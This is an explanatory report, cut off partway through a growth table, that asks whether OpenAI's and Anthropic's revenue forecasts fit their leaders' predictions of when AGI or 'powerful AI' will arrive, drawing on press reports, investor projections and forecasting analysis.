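# Do frontier AI labs' revenue projections fit their leaders' claims about when AGI will arrive?

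## The two sets of statements and why they seem to conflict

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their leaders say AGI is a few years away. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected "powerful capabilities" within two to three years, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said AGI was probably three to five years away. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly forecast that their own revenue will grow very fast but at a slower rate each year, as revenue usually does at a successful software firm.

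In 2025, a commenter on an internet forum compared headlines announcing "AGI by 2027" with Anthropic's projection of $34.5 billion in revenue for 2027. Microsoft was then earning about $250 billion a year, and a company with a machine that could do most office work might be expected to earn much more than a seventh of that. The commenter granted that businesses take time to adopt AI and that developers cannot keep all the value they create, but still thought the revenue figures were useful context for judging the headlines.

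The two sets of statements seem to conflict because customers would pay enormous sums for AGI if a lab had it in a given year, yet the lab forecasts much smaller sums for that year. On this reasoning, the forecast the lab gives prospective investors implies that it does not expect to have AGI by then.

The $34.5 billion was the top of Anthropic's projected range for 2027. Reuters' *Anthropic sees revenue potentially soaring to $34.5 billion in 2027* (2025), relaying a report by the technology news site The Information, put the central scenario at only $12 billion, up from $2.2 billion in 2025. This lower figure at first makes the puzzle worse. But Anthropic then grew much faster than either scenario projected. It took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, which cited a regulatory filing. Anthropic had therefore almost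 matched its highest projection for 2027 fifteen months before the end of that year.

### How a frontier lab earns money

AI labs sell access to their models mainly by subscription or by use. Individuals and firms can pay a fixed monthly fee for a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Customers can also pay according to how many tokens (small units of text, code or images) the model reads and writes. Software companies that build products on a lab's model usually pay by use.

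The two labs rely on different kinds of revenue. About $3.8 billion of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from payment by use and $789 million from subscriptions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). OpenAI said in late 2024 that it earned most of its revenue from ChatGPT subscriptions, according to Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business*. This difference has some bearing on whether the labs' revenue projections fit their leaders' claims about AGI. If AI took over a large share of a customer's work, a lab that charges by use would earn more with every task, whereas a flat subscription would bring in the same sum until the lab raised the price or sold more subscriptions. Financial Express reported that Anthropic calls its business model "pay-for-intelligence" and expects payment by use to remain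 the substantial majority of its revenue.

Labs draw up projections because other people must commit money years ahead. Investors pay for a share in future earnings, and a young company's past earnings are a poor guide to them. *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO* (The Free Press Journal, citing Reuters) reports that when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, its valuation depended on a projection of roughly $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue for 2028. Suppliers also need a lab to have enough future revenue to pay them. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, New York Times) puts the possible total of Anthropic's contracts for computing power and other infrastructure at $807 billion. Anthropic must pay for some of that capacity whether it uses it or not. It held about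 $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026, and most of the rest would have to come from future customers or from new investors and lenders, who would also want to see a forecast.

All this gives a lab reasons to choose its numbers with an audience in mind. The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue run rate tops $65bn* described figures that reach investors shortly before a share sale as by nature part of a pitch. Until Anthropic published its prospectus (the document a US company files with the securities regulator before selling shares to the public) in October 2026, outsiders had to rely largely on leaks and on what the company chose to announce. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI's revenue, but hasn't yet eclipsed it*, warned that leaked figures hardly ever match those companies report once they go public.

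### Recognised revenue and run rate

Recognised revenue is the total sales a company books in its accounts for a completed period. A run rate scales recent sales up to a full year. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of pay-by-use sales by 13, then adds 12 times its monthly subscription revenue (Reuters Breakingviews, quoted in Willison, 2026).

Anthropic recognised $4.59 billion in revenue over 2025, but its run rate at the end of the year was about $9 billion, roughly twice as much. Both figures are correct. Recognised revenue adds up what customers paid over all twelve months, and in January they were paying at about a ninth of December's pace. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the run rate at $1 billion at the start of the year, and press reports put it at $2 billion around the end of March, $3 billion at the end of May, more than $5 billion in August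 and nearly $7 billion in October. Joining all these run rates with straight lines and taking the area underneath gives sales of roughly $4.3 billion for the year, close to what Anthropic recognised.

The faster a company grows, the further its run rate exceeds its revenue over the past year; if sales are flat, the two are equal. OpenAI, which grew more slowly than Anthropic in 2025, recognised $13.07 billion in revenue that year, according to the audited statement that Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites from press reports. Its run rate at the end of the year was about $20 billion, roughly one and a half times as much. Anthropic's run rate was still about twice its revenue over the past year in the autumn of 2026. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts its sales over the twelve months to 30 September at $35 billion, and its run rate on that date was about $71 billion. A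 month later the run rate was $81 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*.

Some revenue projections seem to conflict because they measure different things. Newsmax's *Anthropic Aims to Nearly Triple Revenue in 2026* (2025) reported in October 2025 that Anthropic was aiming for a run rate of $20 billion, or $26 billion at best, at the end of 2026. Not long afterwards, The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* gave a projection of $15.2 billion, which was revenue for the whole of 2026. The lower figure does not by itself show that Anthropic had lost confidence.

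Neither run rate nor recognised revenue is quite the right measure for testing claims about when AGI will arrive. A run rate is based on four weeks of sales, so one strong month can inflate it, and it assumes sales will stay at that pace for a year. Anthropic's run rate of $9 billion at the end of 2025 turned out to be a very poor guide to 2026. Recognised revenue is firmer because auditors check it, but it lags. A lab that built AGI in December 2027 and found eager customers the same week would still report fairly ordinary revenue for 2027. So a modest forecast of recognised revenue for a year conflicts much more with the claim that AGI will exist at the start of that year than with the claim that it will exist by the end.

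### Sales through cloud platforms

OpenAI and Anthropic also count some of their sales differently. Many firms buy AI models through their existing account with a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The provider bills the customer, keeps part of the money and passes the rest to the lab. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reported that if a customer pays $100 for Claude this way, Anthropic books all $100 as revenue and the provider's fee as an expense. On some partner sales, OpenAI books only the money it receives, which is 20 cents on a dollar's worth of tokens, according to Albergotti's sources.

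The accounting question is which company is the principal in the sale and which is the agent. The principal controls the relationship with the customer, is responsible for delivering the product, and books the full price. Anthropic regards itself as the principal. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal for sales on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Both methods follow US accounting rules, as The Decoder pointed out, but the companies still disagree over them. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, claimed in an internal memo that Anthropic's treatment artificially boosts its headline numbers. Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* also expressed doubt that OpenAI's own run rate met the standard of a public company.

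In 2025 Anthropic sold about $2.16 billion through clouds, 47% of its revenue, and paid back roughly $351 million in fees by Reuters' estimate. Subtracting those fees would have lowered its revenue for the year by 8%, to about $4.2 billion. The effect is larger for OpenAI. Albergotti's source said that counting the full price would add up to $8 billion to OpenAI's run rate, which was around $25 billion in the spring of 2026. An adjustment of that size can change which lab looks bigger, but it does much less to explain why the forecasts appear to fall many times short of what the leaders' AGI claims imply.

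### Base case, average and upside

A forecaster who is unsure about the future can describe several scenarios, and it matters which one a headline figure comes from. The base case is the scenario the forecaster presents as central. Osawa, Mascarenhas and Palazzolo, writing in The Information in early 2025, described it as the most likely outcome. An upside scenario describes what happens if things go well. The average, or expected value, is a separate figure, calculated by multiplying the revenue in each scenario by its probability and adding the results.

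A lab's average revenue forecast can be far above its base case when one unlikely scenario is enormous. Suppose that in 2025 a lab gave its 2027 revenue a 60% chance of being $12 billion, a 30% chance of being $34.5 billion, and a 10% chance of being $1 trillion, thanks to AGI. (The probabilities and the $1 trillion are invented.) Its base case would be $12 billion and its average about $118 billion. The lab could show investors $12 billion as its base case and $34.5 billion as its upside, and its chief executive could say in public that AGI might well arrive by 2027, without contradiction. But the chief executive could not honestly say that AGI and the revenue that comes with it will *probably* arrive by 2027, because that scenario would then be the most likely one and belong in the base case. Whether the two sets of statements conflict therefore depends largely on whether a leader said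 AGI "could" or "will" arrive.

The best-known Anthropic projections were upside figures, including the $34.5 billion and a later projection of $70 billion for 2028. The latter came from the company's "most optimistic" forecasts, according to Muppidi in *Anthropic Projects $70 Billion in Revenue, $17 Billion in Cash Flow*. Even these figures may not be the most that the company thought possible, since it has exceeded an optimistic forecast before. Early in 2025, its base case for that year was $2 billion and its optimistic case was $4 billion, and it ended up with $4.59 billion.

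### What might explain the gap

The forum commenter's comparison works only if the forecasts reflect what the labs actually expect, AGI leads to sales quickly, the developer receives much of the value, and the leaders' dates are credible. Each of these assumptions is open to doubt.

Labs may show investors lower revenue projections than they privately expect, because many investors would not believe a forecast that included AGI. Customers may need years to reorganise their work around a new capability, so revenue may lag far behind what labs have developed. Competition may push prices down until most of the value goes to users of AI rather than its developers. Or the leaders may be exaggerating how soon AGI will come, knowingly or not. More than one of these explanations could be true, and each could account for part of the gap.

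A fifth possibility, which hardly existed when the comment appeared, is that the newest projections leave little gap to explain. In November 2026 the investment bank Goldman Sachs expected Anthropic's revenue to exceed $600 billion in 2030, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Snový nárůst tržeb, ale kladná bilance až v roce 2030*, a Czech report on a Financial Times story. New Street Research, a brokerage, forecast $505 billion for the same year, according to CNA's *New Street starts Anthropic coverage with 'buy' rating*. Either sum is at least twice the Microsoft revenue next to which $34.5 billion looked small. But both forecasts come from outside Anthropic, and Goldman Sachs was helping to sell the company's shares when its bankers presented the model orally to a potential investor.

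## What lab leaders have said about when AGI will arrive

A claim about when AGI will arrive has three parts: what the AI will be able to do, when, and how confident the speaker is. Headlines tend to include only the date. "AGI by 2027" could mean a system that outdoes Nobel Prize winners in their own fields or one that handles a routine office job, and the speaker may have said that it *will* exist by then or only that it *could*.

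### What the speakers mean by AGI

OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work, according to Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026). Among the labs' definitions, this one is the most clearly linked to revenue, since economically valuable work is roughly work that somebody pays for. But OpenAI doesn't specify how much the system costs to run or how many copies can run at once, and sales would depend heavily on both.

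Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI", which he sums up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeats the definition he gave in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. Powerful AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming and writing. It would have every tool that a person working remotely has, such as a keyboard and internet access, and use them more skilfully than the most capable people. It would complete tasks that take days or weeks on its own, asking questions when it needed to. It would have no body, but it could operate laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. Its developer could run millions of copies on the hardware used for training, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or together.

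The millions of copies matter most for revenue, because a single artificial genius would have modest sales compared with a workforce of millions. Yet when Anthropic explained the term to the White House in March 2025, it kept the phrase about a country of geniuses but left the number of copies and their speed out of its list of properties.

"Superintelligence" and "the singularity" are even looser terms. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than any person, and the singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI improves itself so fast that people can no longer follow or predict the results. In July 2026, ABC News reported Sam Altman's claim that the singularity had arrived (*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). A month later, OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, said the company was about 80% of the way to AGI. As the terms are usually used, AGI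 comes before the singularity, so at least one of the two men was using his term in an unusual sense.

### Anthropic's claims

Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might also take much longer, and he gave no probability for either.

Anthropic made its best-known prediction five months later, in two versions. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked for advice on an AI Action Plan, and Anthropic sent recommendations. Announcing them on its website, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and attributed this to Amodei's essay, where he had claimed much less. In the submission itself, Anthropic (2025) wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", which is a possibility rather than an expectation and includes all of 2027.

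However, the submission is not always the more cautious of the two. Its introduction states flatly that "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, compared these passages in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* in November 2025. He thought this statement implied a probability of perhaps 80% that powerful AI would be built by January 2029, which could be consistent with a probability of only about 25% by early 2027, or a much higher one. According to Greenblatt, Anthropic was the only AI company with an official AGI timeline, and its co-founder Jack Clark had confirmed in September 2025 that something like the prediction was still the company's view.

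In January 2026, Amodei wrote that there was a "decent chance" that powerful AI would arrive within one to two years and a "very strong chance" that it would come in the next few. The following month, in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he put the chance of a "country of geniuses" within ten years at 90%. He attributed about half of the remaining 10% to possible disruptions, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed its chip factories, and the other half to doubt about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. Later in the interview, he raised the ten-year figure to "99%, 95%".

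He was much less certain of his shorter date, calling one to three years a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing". Taken literally, his odds leave about a 40% chance that powerful AI arrives between early 2029 and early 2036, and a 10% chance that it takes longer. In the same interview, he said he had very high conviction that it would come "within a few years", which is consistent with those odds only if "a few" can mean five or six.

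Amodei also told Patel that he did not believe the industry was "basically at AGI". If a country of geniuses existed, he said, everyone in Washington would know it. He recalled writing that it would come in 2026, maybe 2027, and added that he would not be surprised to be wrong by a year or two. Amodei remembered his 2024 essay as more definite than it was, as his company had a year before.

### OpenAI's claims

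OpenAI's most exact date is for a capability narrower than AGI. In autumn 2025 it announced a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, a system that can do AI research by itself. In a passage that Redwood Research quotes, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company planned its work around such dates but "may be quite wrong about them". Greenblatt could not tell how far the target was a prediction and how far an ambitious goal, and companies do sometimes set targets they expect to miss.

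Altman went further in August 2026, telling TIME magazine that he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI before the end of the year, Infobae reported. He was referring to a new generation of models named Astra, which he hoped would be the company's first to invent new things in a meaningful way. He regards that ability as especially close to AGI. OpenAI's official definition uses a different test, based on economically valuable work. A model might make original discoveries in mathematics and still be unreliable at processing insurance claims, in which case Altman could reasonably say that AGI had arrived even though the model could not yet do most economically valuable work.

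Chen's 80% is an estimate of how far OpenAI has progressed toward AGI, not a probability. Infobae pointed out that there is no agreed scale for measuring that progress. The figure also doesn't imply a date, because the last fifth of the work could take longer than everything before it.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has expressed confidence about reaching AGI without giving a date. In Big Technology's 2026 interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said the company had "definitively answered" how far text models can go: "it is going to go to AGI".

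NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that Altman called for limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence in a post on 30 November. OpenAI added that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future, and that it had paused training of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost". If OpenAI means this, its dates now depend on what it chooses to build as well as what it can build. On 1 December Altman told an Amazon Web Services conference that progress would speed up again in 2027 and that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing known to humanity. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) quoted no date for AGI from the talk, although his own deadline was then a month away.

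### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Hassabis's January 2025 estimate implied that AGI would arrive between early 2028 and early 2030. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, said in April 2024 that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably exist the next year, or within two years. Those two years have now passed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight" but gave no year.

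| When | Speaker | Capability | Date given | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2024 | Musk | AI smarter than the smartest human | 2025, or within two years | "Probably" |
| Oct 2024 | Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* | Powerful AI | As early as 2026, possibly much later | "Could" |
| Jan 2025 | Hassabis | AGI | Three to five years (2028 to 2030) | "Probably" |
| Mar 2025 | Anthropic, website | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "We expect" |
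| Mar 2025 | Anthropic, submission | Powerful AI | As soon as late 2026 or 2027 | "Could" |
| Mar 2025 | Anthropic, submission | Powerful AI | By January 2029 | "Will be built" |
| Jul 2025 | Zuckerberg | Superintelligence | None | "In sight" |
| Autumn 2025 | OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A goal that "may be quite wrong" |
| Jan 2026 | Amodei, essay | Powerful AI | One to two years | "Decent chance" |
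| Jan 2026 | Amodei, essay | Powerful AI | The next few years | "Very strong chance" |
| Feb 2026 | Amodei, to Patel | Country of geniuses | One to three years (2027 to 2029) | About 50%, "a hunch" |
| Feb 2026 | Amodei, to Patel | Country of geniuses | Within ten years | 90%, later "99%, 95%" |
| 2026 | Brockman, to Big Technology | AGI from text models | None | "Definitively" |
| Aug 2026 | Altman, reported by Infobae | A system he would call AGI | By the end of 2026 | Expects it; no number |

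### Greenblatt's test of Anthropic's prediction

Amodei describes powerful AI as "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner," which is hard to check. Greenblatt therefore asked what work an AI that matched Amodei's description would have to be able to automate, and gave three answers.

It would have to do AI research and development with virtually no human help, at least as fast as people would have. In most scientific fields, it would have to be able to do nearly all the research that can be done remotely at any given company or laboratory. It would also have to be able to do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that can be done remotely. Greenblatt thought the developer might lack the computing power to automate all those jobs at once but would have enough to automate a substantial share of such work in the United States, perhaps more than a quarter.

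He would count the prediction as clearly false if AI systems obviously could not do any of these things by the start of July 2027. This is a generous reading of "early 2027", which he would normally take to mean January through April. He expected automated AI research to be the easiest of the three to judge, at least for lab employees, because the labs will try to automate their own work as soon as they can. Outsiders might have to wait longer for an answer if a lab kept its best system to itself.

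Greenblatt put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. To see what Anthropic's date required, he took *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress, and compressed its remaining events into about 60% of the time. On this schedule, AI would have to make research engineers nearly three times as productive by June 2026 and five times by September. It would fully automate research engineering in December and all AI research in February 2027, and powerful AI would arrive in March.

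The measured trend was far slower than the compressed schedule. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of the software tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for them. Extending METR's trend to the end of 2026 gave tasks of about 16 hours, or 3 hours if the AI had to succeed 80% of the time. Greenblatt guessed that the figures for real engineering work inside a lab would be about half as high. On the compressed schedule, by September 2026 AI would usually be completing tasks that take engineers many months.

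One reply is that AI will break the trend by speeding up its own development. But according to an estimate in Redwood Research's post, even if AI made engineers ten times faster, overall AI progress might be only around 70% faster, because it also depends on other things. Greenblatt thought that a large enough breakthrough in methods could also break the trend, but that such breakthroughs happen about once a decade. He was more sympathetic to doubts about the trend itself. AI systems could barely do software engineering on their own eighteen months earlier, so the record was short, and he accepted that this should make everyone less certain. He still expected a further delay of perhaps one to four years after engineering was automated, because the last few skills tend to be the hardest to teach and other kinds of research might lag behind.

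His 6% estimate is a year old and predates the models of 2026. He said he would raise it to about 15% for early 2027, and to 50% by the start of 2031, if by June 2026 AI was making research engineers about three times as productive and usually completing tasks that take weeks. He still thought powerful AI was more likely than not within ten years.

Greenblatt acknowledged a weakness in the test. He had to guess how confident Anthropic was, and settled on 50%. Forecasts made with 50% confidence should fail half the time, so a failure in July 2027 would not by itself show that the company had been unreasonable.

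Greenblatt also expected AI companies to have annualised revenue of around $100 billion by May 2027, in a scenario where he thought powerful AI very unlikely. Anthropic alone had a run rate of $81 billion by the end of October 2026. On his view, sales on this scale do not require powerful AI, so they are poor evidence that it is about to arrive.

### The $100 billion definition

For some years, a clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest early backer, allowed OpenAI to withhold its technology once it had achieved AGI. This gave OpenAI a practical reason to care what counted as AGI, because a lower bar meant Microsoft could lose access sooner to technology it had paid for. The technology writer M.G. Siegler described the clause as a source of power over Microsoft.

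In December 2024 The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed that OpenAI would achieve AGI when it had developed systems capable of generating about $100 billion in total profits, the maximum its earliest investors were entitled to receive. This threshold protected Microsoft's investment, but it is of little use for judging what AI can do. A company that earned $20 billion a year would reach it in five years, and several ordinary technology companies have earned far more than $100 billion in total. A lab could also build a system that met Amodei's description and never reach the threshold because it gave the system away.

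The clause then disappeared in two steps. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and that OpenAI would keep sharing its revenue until the panel did so. Microsoft would also keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel's verdict or through 2030, whichever came first. As late as 27 February 2026, the companies said in a joint statement, quoted by Willison (2026), that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed.

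Exactly two months later they dropped the clause. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, as The Decoder reported. Both arrangements end on fixed dates instead of depending on when AGI arrives. The companies could have agreed to these terms because they doubted AGI would arrive by 2032, or because they expected it soon and wanted to avoid a fight over whether it had arrived. Siegler also found the choice of date hard to interpret. Under the new terms, Altman's claim in August that OpenAI would have AGI within months could no longer cost Microsoft its revenue share.

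### Claims definite enough to compare with revenue

Anthropic's website post of March 2025 is the best candidate for a claim that conflicts with the company's revenue projections, because it defines powerful AI in detail, gives a window of a few months and uses the words "we expect". Read literally, it means the company expected to have powerful AI for most of 2027, when its base case was $12 billion in revenue. The submission doesn't create the same conflict because it uses "could".

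The statement that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration" is harder to explain away. But it allows for any date up to January 2029, so only revenue from 2029 onwards can test it properly. The odds Amodei gave in February 2026 are also best tested against revenue from that period. They are consistent with a 2028 base case without powerful AI, but a probability-weighted forecast for 2029 or 2030 would have to give powerful AI a weight of roughly half or more, depending on how quickly sales follow.

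OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The date is clear and the capability fairly clear, but the researcher would at first work for OpenAI itself, so sales would rise only once its research had led to better products. Altman's deadline of December 2026 is even less useful for checking revenue projections, because he is the judge of whether OpenAI has met it. If he had used OpenAI's own definition, revenue in 2027 would be a fair test. Hassabis gave a usable range, but Google DeepMind's parent company earns most of its money from advertising, so the effect of AGI on total revenue would be harder to isolate. Zuckerberg and Brockman named no date.

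Even the definite claims are about when the technology will exist, and Anthropic never promised to sell powerful AI immediately after developing it. A lab might keep its best system for its own research or withhold it for safety reasons. Each date is therefore the earliest the revenue could begin.

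## What the revenue projections say

Revenue projections for the frontier labs now extend as far as 2030, which covers most of the dates their leaders have given for AGI. Some come from the labs, usually through investors or leaked presentations. Others come from an underwriter (a bank that sells a company's shares to the public for a fee) or from analysts who take no part in the sale. Forecasters have revised these projections so often that a figure is hard to interpret without knowing the month it was made.

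### Anthropic

Early in 2025, Anthropic projected 2027 revenue of $12 billion in its central scenario and $34.5 billion in its best case. By November, its optimistic projections were $4.7 billion for 2025, $15.2 billion for 2026, $38.9 billion for 2027 and $70 billion for 2028, according to The Decoder, which cited The Information. The best case for 2027 had risen by only about an eighth since early in the year.

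The next revision was much larger. In August 2026, *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* (Wang, 2026) reported that Anthropic was projecting 2028 revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion, citing two people familiar with the company's finances. That is nearly three times the $70 billion projected nine months earlier. Wang did not report whether the new projection was a central or an optimistic scenario. If it was central, Anthropic's expectations rose by more than the difference between the two figures, because the $70 billion was a best case.

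Anthropic's lead underwriter, Goldman Sachs, went further. In November 2026 the Financial Times' *Goldman Sachs expects Anthropic revenue to exceed $600bn by 2030* (2026) reported a forecast that the bank's staff had described to a potential investor. Goldman expected about $52 billion in 2026, $136 billion in 2027 and $442 billion in 2029, according to an Arabic account of the same report, Sada El-Balad's *جولدمان ساكس يتوقع قفزة هائلة في إيرادات أنثروبيك إلى 600 مليار دولار* (2026). Teleborsa's *Anthropic, per Goldman Sachs il fatturato sfiorerà i 700 miliardi di dollari* (2026) put Goldman's 2030 figure at about $685 billion, including $586 billion from business customers. The Financial Times reported a 130-fold increase from 2025 and Teleborsa an increase of almost 150-fold, so they may have seen different versions of the forecast.

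None of these accounts gives a figure for 2028, and neither do Hospodářské noviny or Freedom Bunker's *Goldman Lead Bank On Anthropic IPO Projects Revenue Of $600 Billion* (2026), but the figures for the years on either side narrow the range. If revenue grew by the same multiple in 2028 and 2029, it would be about $245 billion in 2028. If growth slowed every year on the way to $685 billion in 2030, 2028 revenue would be between $245 billion and $285 billion. Goldman's projection for 2028 was therefore probably well above Anthropic's own.

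If Anthropic's $190 billion to $200 billion fills the gap instead, revenue would grow by a factor of about 1.4 in 2028 and then about 2.3 in 2029. This odd jump comes from joining two forecasts that different people made three months apart, though a forecaster who thought powerful AI would reach customers in 2029 might project something similar.

CNA reported that New Street Research, the brokerage that forecast $505 billion for 2030, expected $53 billion for 2026. Its 2030 figure is 16% below $600 billion and 26% below $685 billion. New Street had no Anthropic shares to sell, so its lower forecast of the same order makes it less likely that Goldman's was purely a sales pitch. It isn't strong confirmation, though, because New Street was recommending that investors buy the shares, and both forecasters probably relied on much the same information from the company.

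### OpenAI

In April 2025, The Information learned from current and potential investors that OpenAI was projecting revenue of about $129 billion for 2029. *How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years?!* (Battelle, 2025) called this "fantasy". OpenAI's revenue was less than $4 billion in 2024, so it would have to double every year for five years, and in 2025 it more than tripled.

By the third quarter of 2025, OpenAI was projecting revenue of $100 billion for 2028. *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's progress and economics, gives the projected growth for each year. From $13 billion in 2025, revenue would grow 2.3 times in 2026, 2 times in 2027 and 1.6 times in 2028, reaching roughly $30 billion, $60 billion and a little under $100 billion. Half of the 2028 total would come directly from ChatGPT. That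 half equals the revenue from 210 million standard paid subscriptions at 2025 prices. In April 2025, OpenAI had 20 million paid subscriptions of all kinds.

OpenAI has since raised its 2030 revenue forecast at least twice. The Decoder reported that the forecast was $200 billion in November 2025. By February 2026 it was more than $280 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Forecasts Its Revenue Will Top $280 Billion In 2030*. In September OpenAI raised it to $350 billion in a company presentation, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026).

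The February forecast split revenue almost equally between consumers and businesses, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO* (2026). OpenAI was therefore expecting around $140 billion a year from consumers, through subscriptions and perhaps the advertising it had begun to test. This revenue depends on how many people use ChatGPT and how much they or advertisers will pay, so it could grow a great deal without any system that can do a skilled employee's job.

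Reports of the September presentation gave no revenue figures for 2027 to 2029, but OpenAI expected $36 billion in 2026 and a total of $840 billion over the five years to 2030. Growth at a constant rate from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030 would produce a total of only about $760 billion, so OpenAI must have expected faster growth at first and slower growth later. Revenue of $79 billion in 2027, $146 billion in 2028 and $229 billion in 2029 would fit the total. Other paths would fit too, but on any smooth path, OpenAI's projection for 2028 was well above the $100 billion it had projected for that year a year earlier.

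In its latest revision, OpenAI expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), which cited a report by The Information on 1 December. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026) cautioned that the figure might be recognised revenue or a run rate. Recognised revenue seems much more likely, because finanzen.at's *Is OpenAI Accidentally Making the Case for Anthropic?* (2026) gave OpenAI's forecast for 2026 as $35 billion, exactly a third of $105 billion.

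The $105 billion for 2027 is 75% more than OpenAI was planning for that year in the autumn of 2025. It may also be more than the company was planning in September 2026, because steady growth from $105 billion in 2027 to $350 billion in 2030 would bring the five-year total to about $880 billion, $40 billion more than in the September presentation.

### SpaceX and Google

Goldman Sachs also led the share sale of SpaceX, which has acquired Musk's AI company, xAI. Before the shares began trading in June 2026, the bank expected revenue at SpaceX's AI division to rise from $3.2 billion in 2025 to $322 billion by 2030, Freedom Bunker reported. In the space of a few months, Goldman forecast hundredfold growth for one lab and at least 130-fold growth for a competitor, while leading both companies' share sales.

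Goldman's two forecasts and OpenAI's own add up to nearly $1.3 trillion in 2030, but that total would count some money twice. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX's AI division $120.5 billion for computing capacity through 2029, according to Mint, although either company can cancel the contract with 90 days' notice. Part of the division's projected revenue may therefore come from renting computers to a rival rather than selling AI models.

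Google gives no separate revenue projection for Google DeepMind. It uses DeepMind's models throughout its search, advertising and cloud businesses, so it would be hard to estimate how much of those businesses' revenue comes from the models.

### The projections in order

| Reported | Lab | Forecaster | Projected revenue | How it became known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Anthropic | Anthropic | 2027: $12bn central, $34.5bn at best | The Information, relayed by Reuters |
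| Apr 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI | 2029: about $129bn | Investors told The Information; discussed by Battelle |
| Autumn 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI | 2028: $100bn | The Information, relayed by Epoch AI |
| Nov 2025 | Anthropic | Anthropic | At best, 2026: $15.2bn; 2027: $38.9bn; 2028: $70bn | The Information, relayed by The Decoder |
| Nov 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI | 2030: $200bn | The Decoder |
| Feb 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | 2030: over $280bn | Unnamed source, in NDTV Profit |
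| Before Jun 2026 | SpaceX's AI division | Goldman Sachs (underwriter) | 2030: $322bn | Press reports, relayed by Freedom Bunker |
| Aug 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | 2028: $190bn to $200bn | Two unnamed sources, in Wang |
| Sep 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | 2026: $36bn; 2030: $350bn | Company presentation, in CNA |
| Nov 2026 | Anthropic | Goldman Sachs (underwriter) | 2026: $52bn; 2027: $136bn; 2029: $442bn; 2030: over $600bn | Described to an investor; revealed by the Financial Times |
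| Nov 2026 | Anthropic | New Street (analyst) | 2026: $53bn; 2030: $505bn | Research note, in CNA |
| Dec 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | 2026: $35bn; 2027: $105bn | The Information, relayed by CNA and finanzen.at |

### Growth from year to year

The growth multiple for a year is that year's revenue divided by the previous year's, so a multiple of 2 means revenue doubles. Four of the projections are detailed enough to calculate multiples for individual years.

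| Projection | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, autumn 2025 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.6 | – | – |
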